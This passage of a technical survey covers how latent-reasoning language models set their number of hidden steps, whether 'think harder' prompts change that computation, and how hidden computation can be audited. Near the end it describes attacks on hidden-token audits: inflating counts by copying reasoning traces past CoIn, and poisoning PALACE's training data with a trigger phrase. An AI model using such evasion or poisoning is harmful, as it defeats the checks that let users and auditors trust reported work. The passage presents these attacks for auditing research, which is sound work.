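| Solved with six thoughts | 690 |
| Missed with six, solved only with fewer | 125 |
| Missed with six, solved only with more | 17 |
| Missed with six, solved both with fewer and with more | 13 |
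| Not solved with any budget | 474 |

Smaller budgets solved far more of the problems that K = 6 got wrong than larger budgets did. The sweep included six budgets on each side of K = 6, so extra attempts don't explain the difference. The total of 845 problems, or 64%, overstates what a good choice of budget could achieve, because it counts a problem as solved if any of 13 attempts was right, and some of those successes will be luck.

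In Chen and colleagues' tests, all six models had higher average accuracy on GSM8K with six thoughts than with four. GPT-2 with CODI, for example, improved from 36.6% to 42.1%. On SVAMP, which has shorter problems, no model's accuracy changed by more than 1.3 points. Extra thoughts can therefore raise average accuracy even while turning some right answers wrong, at least up to the number used in training.

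### Reasoning that moves into the text

A smaller K doesn't always mean less reasoning, because the model can write out its working after the continuous thoughts end. In an example from Li and colleagues, a GPT-2 model used one continuous thought on a problem about planting trees, then wrote 28 tokens, including three lines of arithmetic, and got the right answer. Written working may also explain why the model solved some of the problems in the sweep only with fewer thoughts.

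Li and colleagues therefore measure the cost of a question as

cost = K + special tokens + all text written afterwards

The special tokens mark the start and end of the thoughts. The total for the tree problem is 1 + 2 + 28 = 31, about twice the average of 14 for a GPT-2 model with six fixed thoughts. Ranking the two by K alone would reverse their order.

### Choosing a budget from the question

Dynamic K-Head chooses the number of thoughts before the first one runs. It is a single linear layer that takes the question's hidden state and scores six possible budgets: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 thoughts. The software then runs exactly the number with the highest score.

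The selector and the language model train together. For the first tenth of training, every question gets six thoughts. After that, the software draws each question's budget at random, mostly from the selector's probabilities, so the language model trains at several depths.

There are no labels for the best budget, so a DeepSeek model rates the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5, and an additional loss trains the selector to treat questions with similar ratings alike and questions with very different ratings differently. This loss does not require harder questions to get more thoughts, which fits the results of the sweep, but it also gives no information about which budget would have produced the right answer.

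The table compares the selector with six fixed thoughts on GSM8K. Each cell gives accuracy, then average cost in tokens by the formula above.

| Model and form of the training solutions | Six fixed thoughts | Dynamic K-Head |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, equations | 52.3% / 15.2 | 54.4% / 12.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, sentences | 46.7% / 15.2 | 50.3% / 17.2 |
| GPT-2, equations | 39.8% / 14.2 | 37.7% / 11.6 |
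| GPT-2, sentences | 37.4% / 14.3 | 32.8% / 12.6 |

Only the first row improves on both measures. The accuracy gain there is 28 problems, and Li and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs. On GPT-2, the selector reduced both computation and accuracy. They suggest the model's small size may explain the lower accuracy.

Much of the token saving on Llama also seems not to depend on adapting the budget to the question. When Li and colleagues gave the difficulty loss more weight, the selector assigned nearly every question the same budget, but the model still scored 52.6% using 10.3 tokens. That is slightly more accurate than a fixed budget of six thoughts, with about a third fewer tokens. Without the difficulty loss, the selector's probabilities hardly varied with the question, and accuracy fell to 50.9%.

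The selector did not use more thoughts on harder problems. On three other arithmetic tests, it averaged between 2.2 and 2.7 thoughts and never chose eight, even on GSM-Hard, which has very large numbers and on which the model scored only 13%.

### When an earlier thought has the better answer

Chen and colleagues looked for the point where further thoughts stop helping. They first used ProsQA, where the model must find a path through a network of linked concepts, and decoded each thought into its most probable candidates. In early thoughts these tended to be concepts near the start of the path, and in later thoughts they tended to be further along. After that, few new candidates appeared, and the probabilities mostly shifted among those already present. Once the right answer had become the most probable candidate, later thoughts still changed the leading candidate, correcting a wrong answer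 in 16.1% of cases and replacing a right one in 15.6%, so they used computation for almost no net gain.

For the arithmetic tests, Chen and colleagues define G_t as the chance of a right answer if the model stops after thought t. The remaining progress is the gap between the best value anywhere in the full run and the best value so far:

Ω_t = max(G_1, …, G_K) − max(G_1, …, G_t)

Suppose the chances after each of six thoughts are 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5. After the third thought, the remaining progress is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, so it is worth continuing. After the fifth, it is zero. If the model runs all six, its chance ends at 0.5, which is worse than if it had stopped after the third.

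The software can't compute Ω_t for a new question because Ω_t depends on thoughts that haven't run yet. Chen and colleagues therefore train a separate estimator, a set of decision trees, on complete runs on questions with known answers. Its inputs describe the last three thoughts: the language model's confidence, how much its predictions have changed, and a compressed version of its hidden state. The language model's weights stay the same.

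The software uses the estimate once, partway through the run, to decide how many thoughts to add. It ranks the estimate against those from a reference set, giving a percentile u between 0 and 1, and runs this fraction of the remaining thoughts:

fraction = ρ_0 + 0.5 · (2u − 1), limited to between 0 and 1

The operator can adjust ρ_0 to change the average budget. With ρ_0 = 0.5, a question at the 80th percentile gets 0.8 of the remaining thoughts. If three remain, that is 2.4 thoughts, so the software runs two more with probability 0.6 and three more with probability 0.4.

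This method saved between 11% and 29% of the thoughts, depending on the model. Across the 18 combinations of model and test, the median gain in accuracy compared with the full run was 1.1 points. The largest gain was 7.2 points, for GPT-2 with Coconut on MultiArith, but that is only 13 of the test's 180 questions. One combination did not improve, although Chen and colleagues say accuracy rose in every setting. On GSM8K, the two Llama models gained only 0.2 and 0.3 points, so for them the benefit was mainly using fewer thoughts.

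A comparison at equal computation gives better evidence that the estimator picks the right questions. With GPT-2 and CODI on GSM8K, the estimator reached 41.1% accuracy with an average of 4.37 thoughts. Randomly giving some questions four thoughts and others five, with the same average, would give about 38.3%. Chen and colleagues also tried predicting the budget from the question alone, as Dynamic K-Head does, and got 38.4%, about the same as the random mixture. But their model was frozen, while Li and colleagues train the selector and the model together. With the best stopping point for every question and the same total computation, accuracy would have been 47.0%.

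Across six pairings of model and test, the estimator beat a simpler signal, the model's own confidence, on all three that used GSM8K but lost to it on the three that used SVAMP or MultiArith. The estimator also needs separate training for each model and task, so confidence is the more practical choice on easy problems.

### Learning to end the sequence

In *Latent Thought Flow* (2026), Zou, Huang and colleagues give the model a stop symbol to use during latent reasoning. After each thought, the output layer computes a probability for this symbol. If the model doesn't stop, it samples the next thought from a normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on the question and the thoughts so far. The model can answer with no thoughts at all, and it must stop once it reaches a maximum, T_max.

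Training gives each sequence of T thoughts a reward:

reward = answer quality · exp(−λ·T)

Answer quality is the sum of a correctness score, which is one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, and a term that grows with the probability the model gives to the right answer. The constant λ sets how much each additional thought reduces the reward. If λ were 0.1, the reward for a sequence of two thoughts would be 1.35 times the reward for an equally good sequence of five.

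Reinforcement learning usually trains a model to maximise its reward, which can lead it to repeat one successful kind of sequence. Zou and colleagues instead use a generative flow network, which learns to produce each sequence with a probability proportional to its reward, so the model can retain several good routes to the same answer. Their method also calculates the reward the model would have received if it had stopped after each earlier thought. If stopping one thought later would have earned more, training lowers the probability of stopping at the earlier thought. Adaptive Computation Time does not make this comparison for the steps after it halts.

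With Llama 3.2 1B, the average number of thoughts varied between tests. ReGuLaR is the strongest of the earlier methods in the comparison.

| Test | Latent Thought Flow | ReGuLaR |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 37.1%, 3.34 thoughts | 34.6%, 3.69 thoughts |
| ASDiv (word problems) | 75.1%, 1.22 thoughts | 72.2%, 1.24 thoughts |
| DU (data understanding) | 66.8%, 1.18 thoughts | 59.9%, 1.20 thoughts |
| GSM-Hard | 8.7%, 3.97 thoughts | 8.3%, 4.10 thoughts |

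The model used more thoughts on the tests where it scored lowest, as an adaptive budget should. But these are averages for whole tests, so they don't show that harder questions within a test get more thoughts. The gain over ReGuLaR was mostly in accuracy, since the two methods used almost the same number of thoughts.

Zou and colleagues' absolute scores are surprisingly low. They report 13.3% on GSM8K for CODI and 15.7% for written reasoning with this Llama model, while Li and colleagues got 52.3% and 62.3%. Latent Thought Flow's 37.1% is well below what Li and colleagues got with six fixed thoughts. Zou and colleagues gave every method the same limited training budget, which may have left some undertrained. Their results support the claim that Latent Thought Flow beats its competitors under those conditions, but not the broader claim that it beats reasoning in words.

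Replacing the paper's training objective with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, raised the average number of thoughts over the first three tests from 1.9 to 12.3 and lowered accuracy from 59.7% to 47.5%. As with the ponder cost, an operator can't change λ after training. The operator can still lower T_max, but this affects only the questions on which the model would otherwise exceed the new limit.

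### Filler, pauses and a private vocabulary

Filler tokens are the easiest of these to budget because they appear in the text as dots or other symbols and can be counted. Anyone who writes the prompt can choose how many to include, but that number doesn't adapt to the question. Whether they help depends on the model. Dots improved DeepSeek V3's answers but not those of the older Claude 2 and GPT-3.5.

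In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) trained models to use 128 identical pause tokens before answering. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 82.4% to 78.6%. But the original model wrote about 1,200 tokens per problem, while the version with pauses wrote only about 14 besides the pauses. The result shows that pauses were a poor substitute for written working, but they could still help a model that has to answer at once.

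Abstract Chain-of-Thought adds 64 new tokens to the vocabulary, which are named with letters and have no meaning at first. Before answering, the model produces up to 128 of them, and it can stop earlier by producing a closing marker. Unlike filler dots, these tokens can differ from one another, so each one can carry up to six bits (2⁶ = 64) from the end of one forward pass to the start of the next. A sequence of them can therefore support a calculation with many successive steps.

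The model has to learn to use tokens that start out meaningless, and training does this in two phases:

- In the warm-up, the model sees a question, a written solution, a sequence of abstract tokens and the answer. The abstract tokens can draw on the written solution, but the answer can draw only on the question and the abstract tokens, so any help from the solution has to pass through them. The model then practises producing the tokens from the question alone. Ramji and colleagues repeat this cycle three times.
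- In reinforcement learning, the model produces several abstract sequences and answers for each question. Another language model scores the results, and training makes the better ones more likely.

Reinforcement learning without the warm-up left Qwen3-8B at 82.0% on MATH-500, no better than before training. The table gives accuracy and average token count, including answer tokens, for the full method and its main competitors.

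| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond (science) | AIME 2025 (harder maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.4% / 1,205 | 44.9% / 767 | 23.3% / 3,981 |
| Trained on answers without reasoning | 85.8% / 394 | 39.4% / 499 | 18.9% / 2,745 |
| Trained to reason in words | 92.6% / 1,671 | 51.5% / 1,382 | 25.6% / 9,343 |
| Abstract Chain-of-Thought | 90.8% / 144 | 50.5% / 174 | 24.4% / 3,438 |

On the first two tests, the method scored within two points of written reasoning while using about a tenth of the tokens. On AIME, the model used 3,438 tokens, of which at most 128 could be abstract. More than 3,300 must have been ordinary text, so the cap on abstract tokens limited only a small part of the model's work. The tree-planting example has the same problem on a much smaller scale.

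Shuffling the tokens in the abstract sequence lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6% to 82.8%, so the model does use the sequence, and the order of its tokens matters. An operator can also cut the sequence short, but with only 32 tokens accuracy fell to 84.6%, slightly below that of the model trained on answers alone. A budget much smaller than the one used in training can therefore remove the whole benefit.

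### Looping over a block of blank positions

Coconut's thoughts have to run one after another. In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) present LOTUS, which inserts all its latent positions at once, as K blocks of c blank tokens between the question and the answer, and loops the model over the whole set R times. The main experiments use K = 6, c = 25 and R = 6, which makes 150 positions. Each block corresponds to one step of the written solution, and training requires the final state at each position to predict the matching token of that step.

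With Llama 3.2 3B, LOTUS scored 70.0% on GSM8K, compared with 71.5% for written reasoning and 60.8% for CODI. Its latent phase took 133 milliseconds per question, compared with 339 for written reasoning and 88 for CODI. When the training solutions were in full sentences, LOTUS matched the accuracy of written reasoning, and its latent phase was 6.9 times as fast as writing out the reasoning.

LOTUS saves time but doesn't reduce computation. Six loops over 150 positions amount to 900 single-position passes through the model. In Li and colleagues' experiments with a smaller Llama model on the same kind of data, a written solution and its answer took about 34 such passes. LOTUS is still faster because the hardware can process the 150 positions together. However, Fan and colleagues measured the delay with one question at a time, and a server already busy with other users' questions would probably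 gain less.

LOTUS separates the width of the computation (the number of positions) from its depth (the number of loops). The operator can change the width at run time. Raising it from six positions to 300 added only 30 milliseconds of delay and increased accuracy from 51.4% to 70.5%, with nearly all the gain coming by 150 positions. The number of loops has a larger effect on both delay and accuracy.

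| Loops R | One model, trained with six loops | Separate model trained with R loops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.7% | not tested |
| 2 | 40.0% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 23.2% |
| 4 | 63.5% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 68.7% | 68.1% |
| 6 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 7 | 69.3% | not tested |

The model trained with six loops did much better at two or three loops than models trained for those numbers. An operator who wants to use less compute may therefore do better to train a deeper model and stop it early. The small drop at seven loops is within the normal variation between training runs, so it isn't evidence that the extra loop did harm. Fan and colleagues never varied the number of blocks. They chose six because 99% of GSM8K solutions have at most six steps, and other problems may need a different number.

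### What an operator can count and cap

Whoever runs the model can count these steps exactly, but the unit differs between methods. A thought in CODI is one position passing through the model once, while a loop in LOTUS processes 150 positions.

| Method | What sets the number | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut and CODI | The designer's training schedule, the same for every question | Usually six thoughts |
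| Dynamic K-Head | A selector that uses only the question | Eight thoughts |
| Remaining-progress estimate | An estimator partway through the run | The model's preset, six or ten thoughts |
| Latent Thought Flow | The model's stop symbol after each thought | T_max |
| Abstract Chain-of-Thought | The model's closing marker | 128 tokens |
| Filler in the prompt | The person who writes the prompt | The room left in the prompt |
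| LOTUS | The designer, though the operator can change c and R | None built in, but no gain past the trained R |

Every adaptive method in the table also has a fixed maximum, so an operator can guarantee that no question exceeds a given number of latent steps. These maximums don't limit the text that follows, so to cap the total effort the operator also needs an ordinary limit on written tokens. The AIME results suggest that this second limit would matter more on hard problems.

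## Why telling a latent reasoner to think harder or less is unreliable

Operators limit loops and latent thoughts through software, but users often have only the prompt. They might add "think harder" to a difficult question or "answer quickly" to an easy one. A model that reasons in text may respond by writing out longer or shorter reasoning. In a latent reasoner, the request changes the number of hidden steps only if the design lets the prompt's wording affect when computation stops.

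### From the words to the number of steps

Asking a model to think harder or less can't change the number of loops per token if that number is fixed, as in Nanbeige4.2-3B or Huginn. Nor can it change Coconut's fixed number of continuous thoughts. The request still changes what goes into the loops, so it may change the answer. It may also make the model write more, and each extra token goes through its own loops. If "think harder" led Huginn to write 100 more tokens at 32 loops each, the model would apply 13,200 more layers. But a reader could count those tokens, and the computation per token would stay the same.

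A request to think harder or less can influence a learned gate such as Ouro's, because it affects the hidden states of later tokens through attention. The gate's stopping probability is λ = σ(w·s + b), where s is the hidden state. If the request changes s by δ, the score inside the sigmoid changes by w·δ, so only the part of δ that lies along w affects λ. A request can therefore change the state and the answer a great deal without changing λ. The sign of w·δ is also uncertain, so "think harder" might make the model stop sooner.

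A learned stop symbol, such as the one in Latent Thought Flow, can similarly let a request influence how long the model reasons. The output layer can learn to make stopping less likely after "think harder", but only if training links different requests to different lengths. The reward in Latent Thought Flow does not depend on matching a requested length.

The most direct way to control effort is a setting outside the prompt, such as low, medium or high, which software converts into a loop count, so the model doesn't have to interpret any words. A provider could also have software search the prompt for "think harder" and raise the setting. The phrase would then work reliably, but only because the software responds to it.

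### A gate that moves in whole loops

A request can shift the gate in the right direction without changing the number of loops. Suppose a model can run up to eight loops, its gate gives the same λ at every loop, and the operator has set the exit threshold at 0.8. The table shows the cumulative exit probability after each loop.

| λ | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | Loop 4 | Exit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
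| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | | 3 loops |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.83 | | 3 loops |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 4 loops |

Any λ between about 0.415 and 0.553 gives three loops. If "think harder" lowers λ from 0.50 to 0.45, the model still runs three loops. If it lowers λ to 0.40, the model runs a fourth, which adds a third more looped computation. A request to think less also has no effect unless it raises λ above about 0.553.

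The result also depends on a threshold that the user can't see. With the threshold at 0.85 instead of 0.8, the same drop from 0.50 to 0.45 does add a loop. A phrase may therefore stop working when the operator changes the threshold.

Over many tokens the jumps average out. Suppose the values of λ in a long answer are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.6, and a request lowers each of them by 0.01. About one token in ten crosses a boundary and gets another loop, so the average number of loops per token rises by about 0.1. An operator with logs from thousands of tokens could detect this effect, but a user with one question couldn't rely on it.

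### Why ordinary training doesn't supply the link

None of the gate training objectives described so far rewards the model for following a request about depth. Ouro's gate learns to continue when the last loop lowered the prediction error. A gate that did this perfectly would stop if another loop wouldn't improve the answer to 2 + 2, even if the user had asked for more thought.

The model may also lack a count of its steps, because many looped designs, unlike LoopFormer, don't give the core information about how far the run has progressed. The state may still contain clues to the loop number, for instance if it grows with every loop, but the model would have to learn to use them. Continuous thoughts make steps easier to count, because each one has its own position in the sequence and the model has information about positions.

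Users need a count of the steps a model ran to tell whether a request to think harder worked, because more steps don't reliably improve the answer. A model could run more steps as requested and give a worse answer, as Ouro does on maths when an operator raises its loop count from four to eight. It could also give a better answer without running more steps, because the new wording changed what it computed.

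### What it takes to control written reasoning

Written reasoning is easier to control than latent reasoning because software can count the tokens and training can reward the right number. Without such training, models often fail to follow even requests about what they write. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, told models to give only the final answer. On open-ended questions, strict instructions raised the share of answer-only responses from near zero to about 40%, averaged over five models with their thinking modes off, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. With its thinking mode off and no other instruction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out some inference in 99.9% of its open-ended responses.

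Lei and colleagues make no claim about latent computation, and a response containing only the answer would not show that latent computation had decreased. When an ordinary transformer writes fewer tokens, it does less computation in total but the same amount of hidden computation per token.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow requests about length. They added "Think for n tokens" to each of 40,000 maths questions, with n drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and used reinforcement learning with the reward

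reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 · |n − tokens written|

A response 500 tokens off target loses 0.15. One that is more than about 3,300 tokens off loses more than a right answer earns.

The next table gives two measures of how far response lengths were from the requested length. The average error compares the mean length with the requested length, so responses that are too long cancel out those that are too short. These errors don't cancel in the root-mean-square (RMS) error, so it is a better guide to what one user will get.

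| Questions | Average error | RMS error | Average error after more training | RMS error after more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, as in training | 3.0% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| General reasoning | 21.2% | 31.4% | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| General knowledge | 40.5% | 42.6% | 23.6% | 33.5% |

An error of 18% on a request for 2,000 tokens is about 370 tokens. The larger errors on general knowledge questions came mainly from requests for long reasoning, which those questions rarely need. More training made the lengths more precise but seemed to lower accuracy slightly at the longest budgets. So even after hundreds of training steps on this skill, a model follows a length request less well when the requested length doesn't suit the question.

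Words associated with checking and self-correction appeared about twice as often, relative to length, in L1's 4,096-token responses as in its 512-token ones. In one example with a 512-token request, the model added 104,976 and 186,624, got 391,600 and gave a wrong answer. With 3,600 tokens, it got the correct sum of 291,600 and the right answer. A reader can find the addition error in the text, but couldn't if the model had done the addition in a hidden state.

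The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a model trained with the same kind of reward on budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. For about the first 300 training steps, the model was rewarded for matching the budget exactly, and for another 100 it was rewarded for staying within it.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *BudgetThinker* that stating the budget once in the prompt is not enough. Their software inserts eight special tokens into the reasoning, spaced evenly over the budget, to mark how much remains. During reinforcement learning, the gap between actual length and budget closed faster and more steadily with these reminders than without them.

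They trained the model first with a budget of 6,000 tokens, then with 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000, and finally with a mixture. The table shows the share of MATH-500 answers that ended within budget.

| Reinforcement learning so far | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 6,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 6,000 only | 47.0% | 67.8% | 76.2% | 85.6% |
| Down to 2,000 in stages | 86.8% | 95.4% | 97.2% | 98.6% |
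| Then a mixture of budgets | 79.8% | 95.4% | 95.0% | 97.2% |

The model had the reminders at every stage, so they can't explain the improvement from the first row to the others. Much of that improvement must have come from practice with short budgets. This measure also counts any answer shorter than the budget as a success, which is easy to achieve when the budget is 10,000 tokens. L1 came within 3% of the requested length on average without any reminders. Together, the two results suggest that reminders help, but they don't suggest that a single stated budget must fail.

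In *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) control reasoning length without retraining the language model. They train a small separate network to predict how much more the model will write. At the start of each paragraph, this network estimates, for every possible next token, the chance that the reasoning would finish within budget if the model chose that token. The software multiplies the model's probability for each token by this chance and rescales the results to sum to one.

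Suppose the model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.6 and "Therefore" 0.4, and the chances of finishing within budget are 0.2 after "Wait" and 0.8 after "Therefore". Multiplying each probability by its chance of finishing gives 0.12 and 0.32, so after rescaling, the probability of "Therefore" rises to 0.73. Adjusting the probabilities this way kept at least 75% of MATH-500 responses within budget on three models, with a median length close to the budget. A seven-billion-parameter model solved 88.2% of the problems using an average of 1,329 reasoning tokens, compared with 86.0% and 1,547 tokens under a hard cut-off.

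The operator sets the budget as a number, so the user's wording doesn't affect it. The method also needs a list of candidate words to reweight, and a continuous thought isn't chosen from such a list. A latent version could reweight the probability of stopping instead, but an exit threshold already gives the operator similar control.

### Can a model change its internal states on request?

A request could still affect a gate that was never trained on requests if language models could shift their hidden states in a particular direction when asked. Several researchers have tested whether ordinary transformers can do this.

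The clearest positive results come from requests that name a concept. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it. He measured how closely the hidden states over the sentence matched a vector for that word. The match was stronger after "think about" than after "don't think about", but it was above the baseline even after "don't think about". Every model he tested showed this effect. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) extends the result to a model that processes images. In layers 37 to 61, the instruction to imagine a concept produced a closer match than the instruction not to think about it for 95 to 99% of concepts. For an unrelated third concept, the figure was between 35 and 59%, with no consistent advantage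 for either instruction.

But "think harder" doesn't name a concept that corresponds to a gate's direction w. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested directions that the prompt didn't name. They adapted neurofeedback, a method in which people try to change a signal measured from their own brains. They chose a direction in the hidden states of Llama and Qwen models and labelled example sentences by where their states fell along it. They then showed a model up to 256 labelled sentences and asked it to imitate one of the labels.

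The states moved in the requested direction when the models wrote their own sentences, but the effect was much smaller when the researchers supplied the sentence, and close to zero in early layers. The models had more control over directions that had a clear meaning, such as the difference between moral and immoral behaviour, or that accounted for much of the natural variation between sentences. A gate's w may not be one of these directions.

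Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that a model can succeed at the first task without access to its own states. If all the sentences with one label describe kind behaviour, the model only has to write another sentence about kind behaviour. To rule this out, they had the model repeat a fixed sentence 50 times and gave it only a score after each repetition. In a test with a sentiment probe, the hidden states became more positive over time whether the score rewarded positive states, rewarded negative ones or was random. Across four models and three datasets, the feedback had a statistically significant effect in some comparisons, but the effects were small and inconsistent.

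A larger follow-up, *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026), found a little control in some models. It used 42 scores, most of them hard to guess from the text, and rescaled each so that 100 points covered nearly the whole range found in ordinary sentences. When models could write freely, the best of them moved its own score by 24 points, but other models of similar ability moved that score about as much by writing sentences for it to process. With the sentence fixed, seven of the ten models showed no control. In the other three, Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, scores were up to two points higher when the model was asked to raise them than when it was asked to lower them. Telling the models how the score worked rarely helped.

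A change of two points out of 100 could still add a loop for a token that was already close to a boundary, as in the gate example. But these models received a numerical score after every attempt and had up to 30 turns to improve it, whereas someone who types "think harder" into an ordinary chat gives the model no feedback about its gate.

More basically, these experiments measure what a model represents, not how much it computes. The hardware ran the same layers for each token whether the model was told to think about aquariums or not to think about them. The same limit applies to an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, described by Baldelli and colleagues, in which a model silently counted the characters in each line of a passage and its hidden states contained the right number. A request can therefore start a specific hidden calculation without adding any steps.

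No experiment in this section measured how many steps a looped or continuous-thought model ran after being told to think harder. The argument that such requests are unreliable therefore relies on how the stopping mechanisms work and on the analogy with written reasoning. One result from Budget Guidance is some evidence against it. Its length predictor takes the language model's hidden states as input, much as a gate does. At the first token of reasoning, it predicted longer reasoning after a prompt that encouraged it than after one that asked for concision (p = 0.0028). Hidden states can therefore contain information about requested effort that a small trained network can detect. But this network was trained to predict the length of written reasoning, which such prompts can affect. A halting gate trained on the benefit of another loop has no comparable reason to respond to them.

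### Training on requests paired with depths

The best reply to all this is that the link is missing only because nobody has trained it into these designs. L1's model also had to learn to follow a token count. A designer could pair each training question with a requested number of continuous thoughts, T*, and use a similar reward:

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − α · |T* − T|

L1's value of α would be far too small for a model that uses one to eight thoughts. The largest possible miss, seven thoughts, would carry a penalty of only 0.002, while L1's largest possible miss, 3,900 tokens, carried a penalty of 1.17. To make the two penalties equal, α would have to be about 0.17.

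A gate could learn from direct targets instead. For a request of three loops, the target for λ would be 0 after the first two loops and 1 after the third. The gate could also receive the number of loops remaining, something like BudgetThinker's reminders. The rest of the model would also need training at all the requested depths, or it might run eight loops as requested but give a worse answer.

Training a model to follow "think harder" is more difficult than training it to follow "use six thoughts", because the designer has to decide how much more thinking "harder" means. It could mean, for instance, two more thoughts than the model would otherwise use on that question. An ordinary setting avoids this problem, so verbal instructions are mainly useful when a setting isn't precise enough, such as when a user wants more computation for one step of a calculation but not for the rest of the answer.

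To show that the training worked, developers would have to record how many steps the model executes on the same questions when the effort request changes. They would also need control phrases of similar length that don't mention effort, since any added words change the hidden states. For looped models, they should report loops per token separately from the number of tokens written, because otherwise a model that responds to "think harder" only by writing more would appear to have changed its latent computation.

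Tests should check that the number of steps rises with the number requested, and should report the error for individual questions as well as the average. L1's average error was 3%, but its RMS error was six times as large. Tests should also include new wordings and subjects outside the training data, where L1 was least precise, and requests that conflict with the difficulty of the question, such as eight thoughts for a simple sum.

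Finally, the extra steps have to contribute to the answer. A model could earn the reward for length by reaching its answer after two thoughts and doing nothing useful in the next six. Developers could check for this by asking for eight thoughts, stopping the model after two, and testing whether its answers are just as accurate.

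## Checking how much a model computed when there is no text to read

A claim that a model "thought for eight loops" could mean that the hardware ran eight loops, that the later loops changed the answer, or that the model used the loops to do the reasoning the question requires. Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others. For example, stopping the model after two loops can test whether the last six improved its answers, but not whether a provider that charges for eight loops ran them all, or whether the model used them to work out the problem.

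### Whether the steps ran

The simplest record is a log of the loop at which the model stopped, but such a log can understate how much the model computed. According to *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, Ouro's released code runs every loop and applies the gate at every token. It then uses the hidden state from the first loop whose cumulative exit probability reaches the threshold, so the threshold can change the answer but doesn't reduce computation. If the gate picks loop 2, the log records two loops even though the hardware ran four.

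A counter inside the shared block would reliably log how many times the block executes. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* estimates its savings from complete runs, so it also tests stopping the computation early on 600 questions. The exit loop and answer matched those from the complete runs every time. This confirms what a shortened run would answer, but not how much time it would save.

Timing a model is a poor substitute for counting its steps, because the same step can take much longer on one task than on another. On one graphics card, a single Ouro loop took 20.7 milliseconds on OpenBookQA, 79.9 on CommonsenseQA and 148.8 on HellaSwag. Four loops on OpenBookQA therefore take about as long as one on CommonsenseQA. The prompts for CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag included ten worked examples. Timing is more useful when only the stopping rule changes. When Pappone and colleagues loosened a threshold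 on the same model, the time per token fell by more than a third.

A provider can also wait before replying, so a slow reply doesn't prove that the model did much work. A fast reply is better evidence because it limits how much work the model could have done. If loops can't overlap and each takes at least 20 milliseconds, a reply after 50 milliseconds can't have used four loops. But this argument requires knowing the provider's hardware.

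An energy meter can't easily separate requests that share a chip. Suppose a chip draws 600 watts for a tenth of a second while it serves 30 requests. The meter records 60 joules for the whole batch, or two joules per request on average, but it doesn't show whether one request ran eight loops and the rest ran two. The provider could also run useless calculations to raise the reading.

The best check is for an auditor to replay the request on a trusted copy of the model. The auditor needs the weights, the software settings, the full input and any random numbers that the original run used, such as Huginn's starting noise. A matching answer alone is weak evidence, because fewer loops often produce the same words. Hidden states and probabilities are better to compare because they usually keep changing from loop to loop, but the comparison has to allow for rounding differences between machines.

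Replaying every request would double the computation, but replaying a random sample can be enough to catch a provider that skips loops. The provider would have to commit to a record of each request's hidden states before learning which requests the auditor will replay. If the provider skipped loops on 5% of requests and the auditor replayed 60 at random, the auditor would have about a 4.6% chance of missing all the shortened ones.

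### Audits that rely on the provider's own evidence

Researchers already study how to check hidden work because many providers charge for reasoning text that they don't show. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation, which says that users can't see reasoning tokens but pay for them as output. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) proposes that audits test both whether the reported token count is plausible and whether the tokens contributed to the answer.

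*CoIn* (2025) presents an audit for detecting inflated counts of hidden reasoning tokens. The provider divides the hidden reasoning into blocks and commits to them with cryptographic fingerprints, so it can't swap them later. A third party then samples some blocks and scores how closely their meaning matches the answer. The paper reports that this audit detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts.

In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked this audit as a dishonest provider might. They raised the reported count by 1,469% on average without detection by repeatedly copying the whole reasoning trace. The auditor could reject exact copies, but adding a few tokens to each copy evaded that check and still inflated the count by 687%. The fingerprints prove that the provider committed to certain blocks, but they don't prove that the model generated those blocks while answering.

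Hoque and colleagues also attacked PALACE, the *Predictive Auditing* method for estimating the length of hidden reasoning from the question and the answer. PALACE learns from data the provider supplies. They put the phrase "Think harder" at the start of 5.2% of the training answers and inflated those examples' token counts. PALACE then overestimated the reasoning length for almost every answer with that phrase, by 247% on average.

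Both audits depend on evidence that the provider controls, and so would an audit based on reported loop counts. Loops are in some ways harder to audit than hidden text, because a loop count has no content to check for relevance to the answer, as an auditor could do with a fabricated block of reasoning. The auditor may not be able to estimate the number of loops from the question either, since Moosa and colleagues found no correlation between the number of loops and the complexity of maths word problems.

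Fixed loop counts make auditing easier. If a model always runs four loops, an auditor only has to verify that the provider ran the declared program on the declared weights. If the depth varies, the evidence also has to include how many times the block ran for each request.

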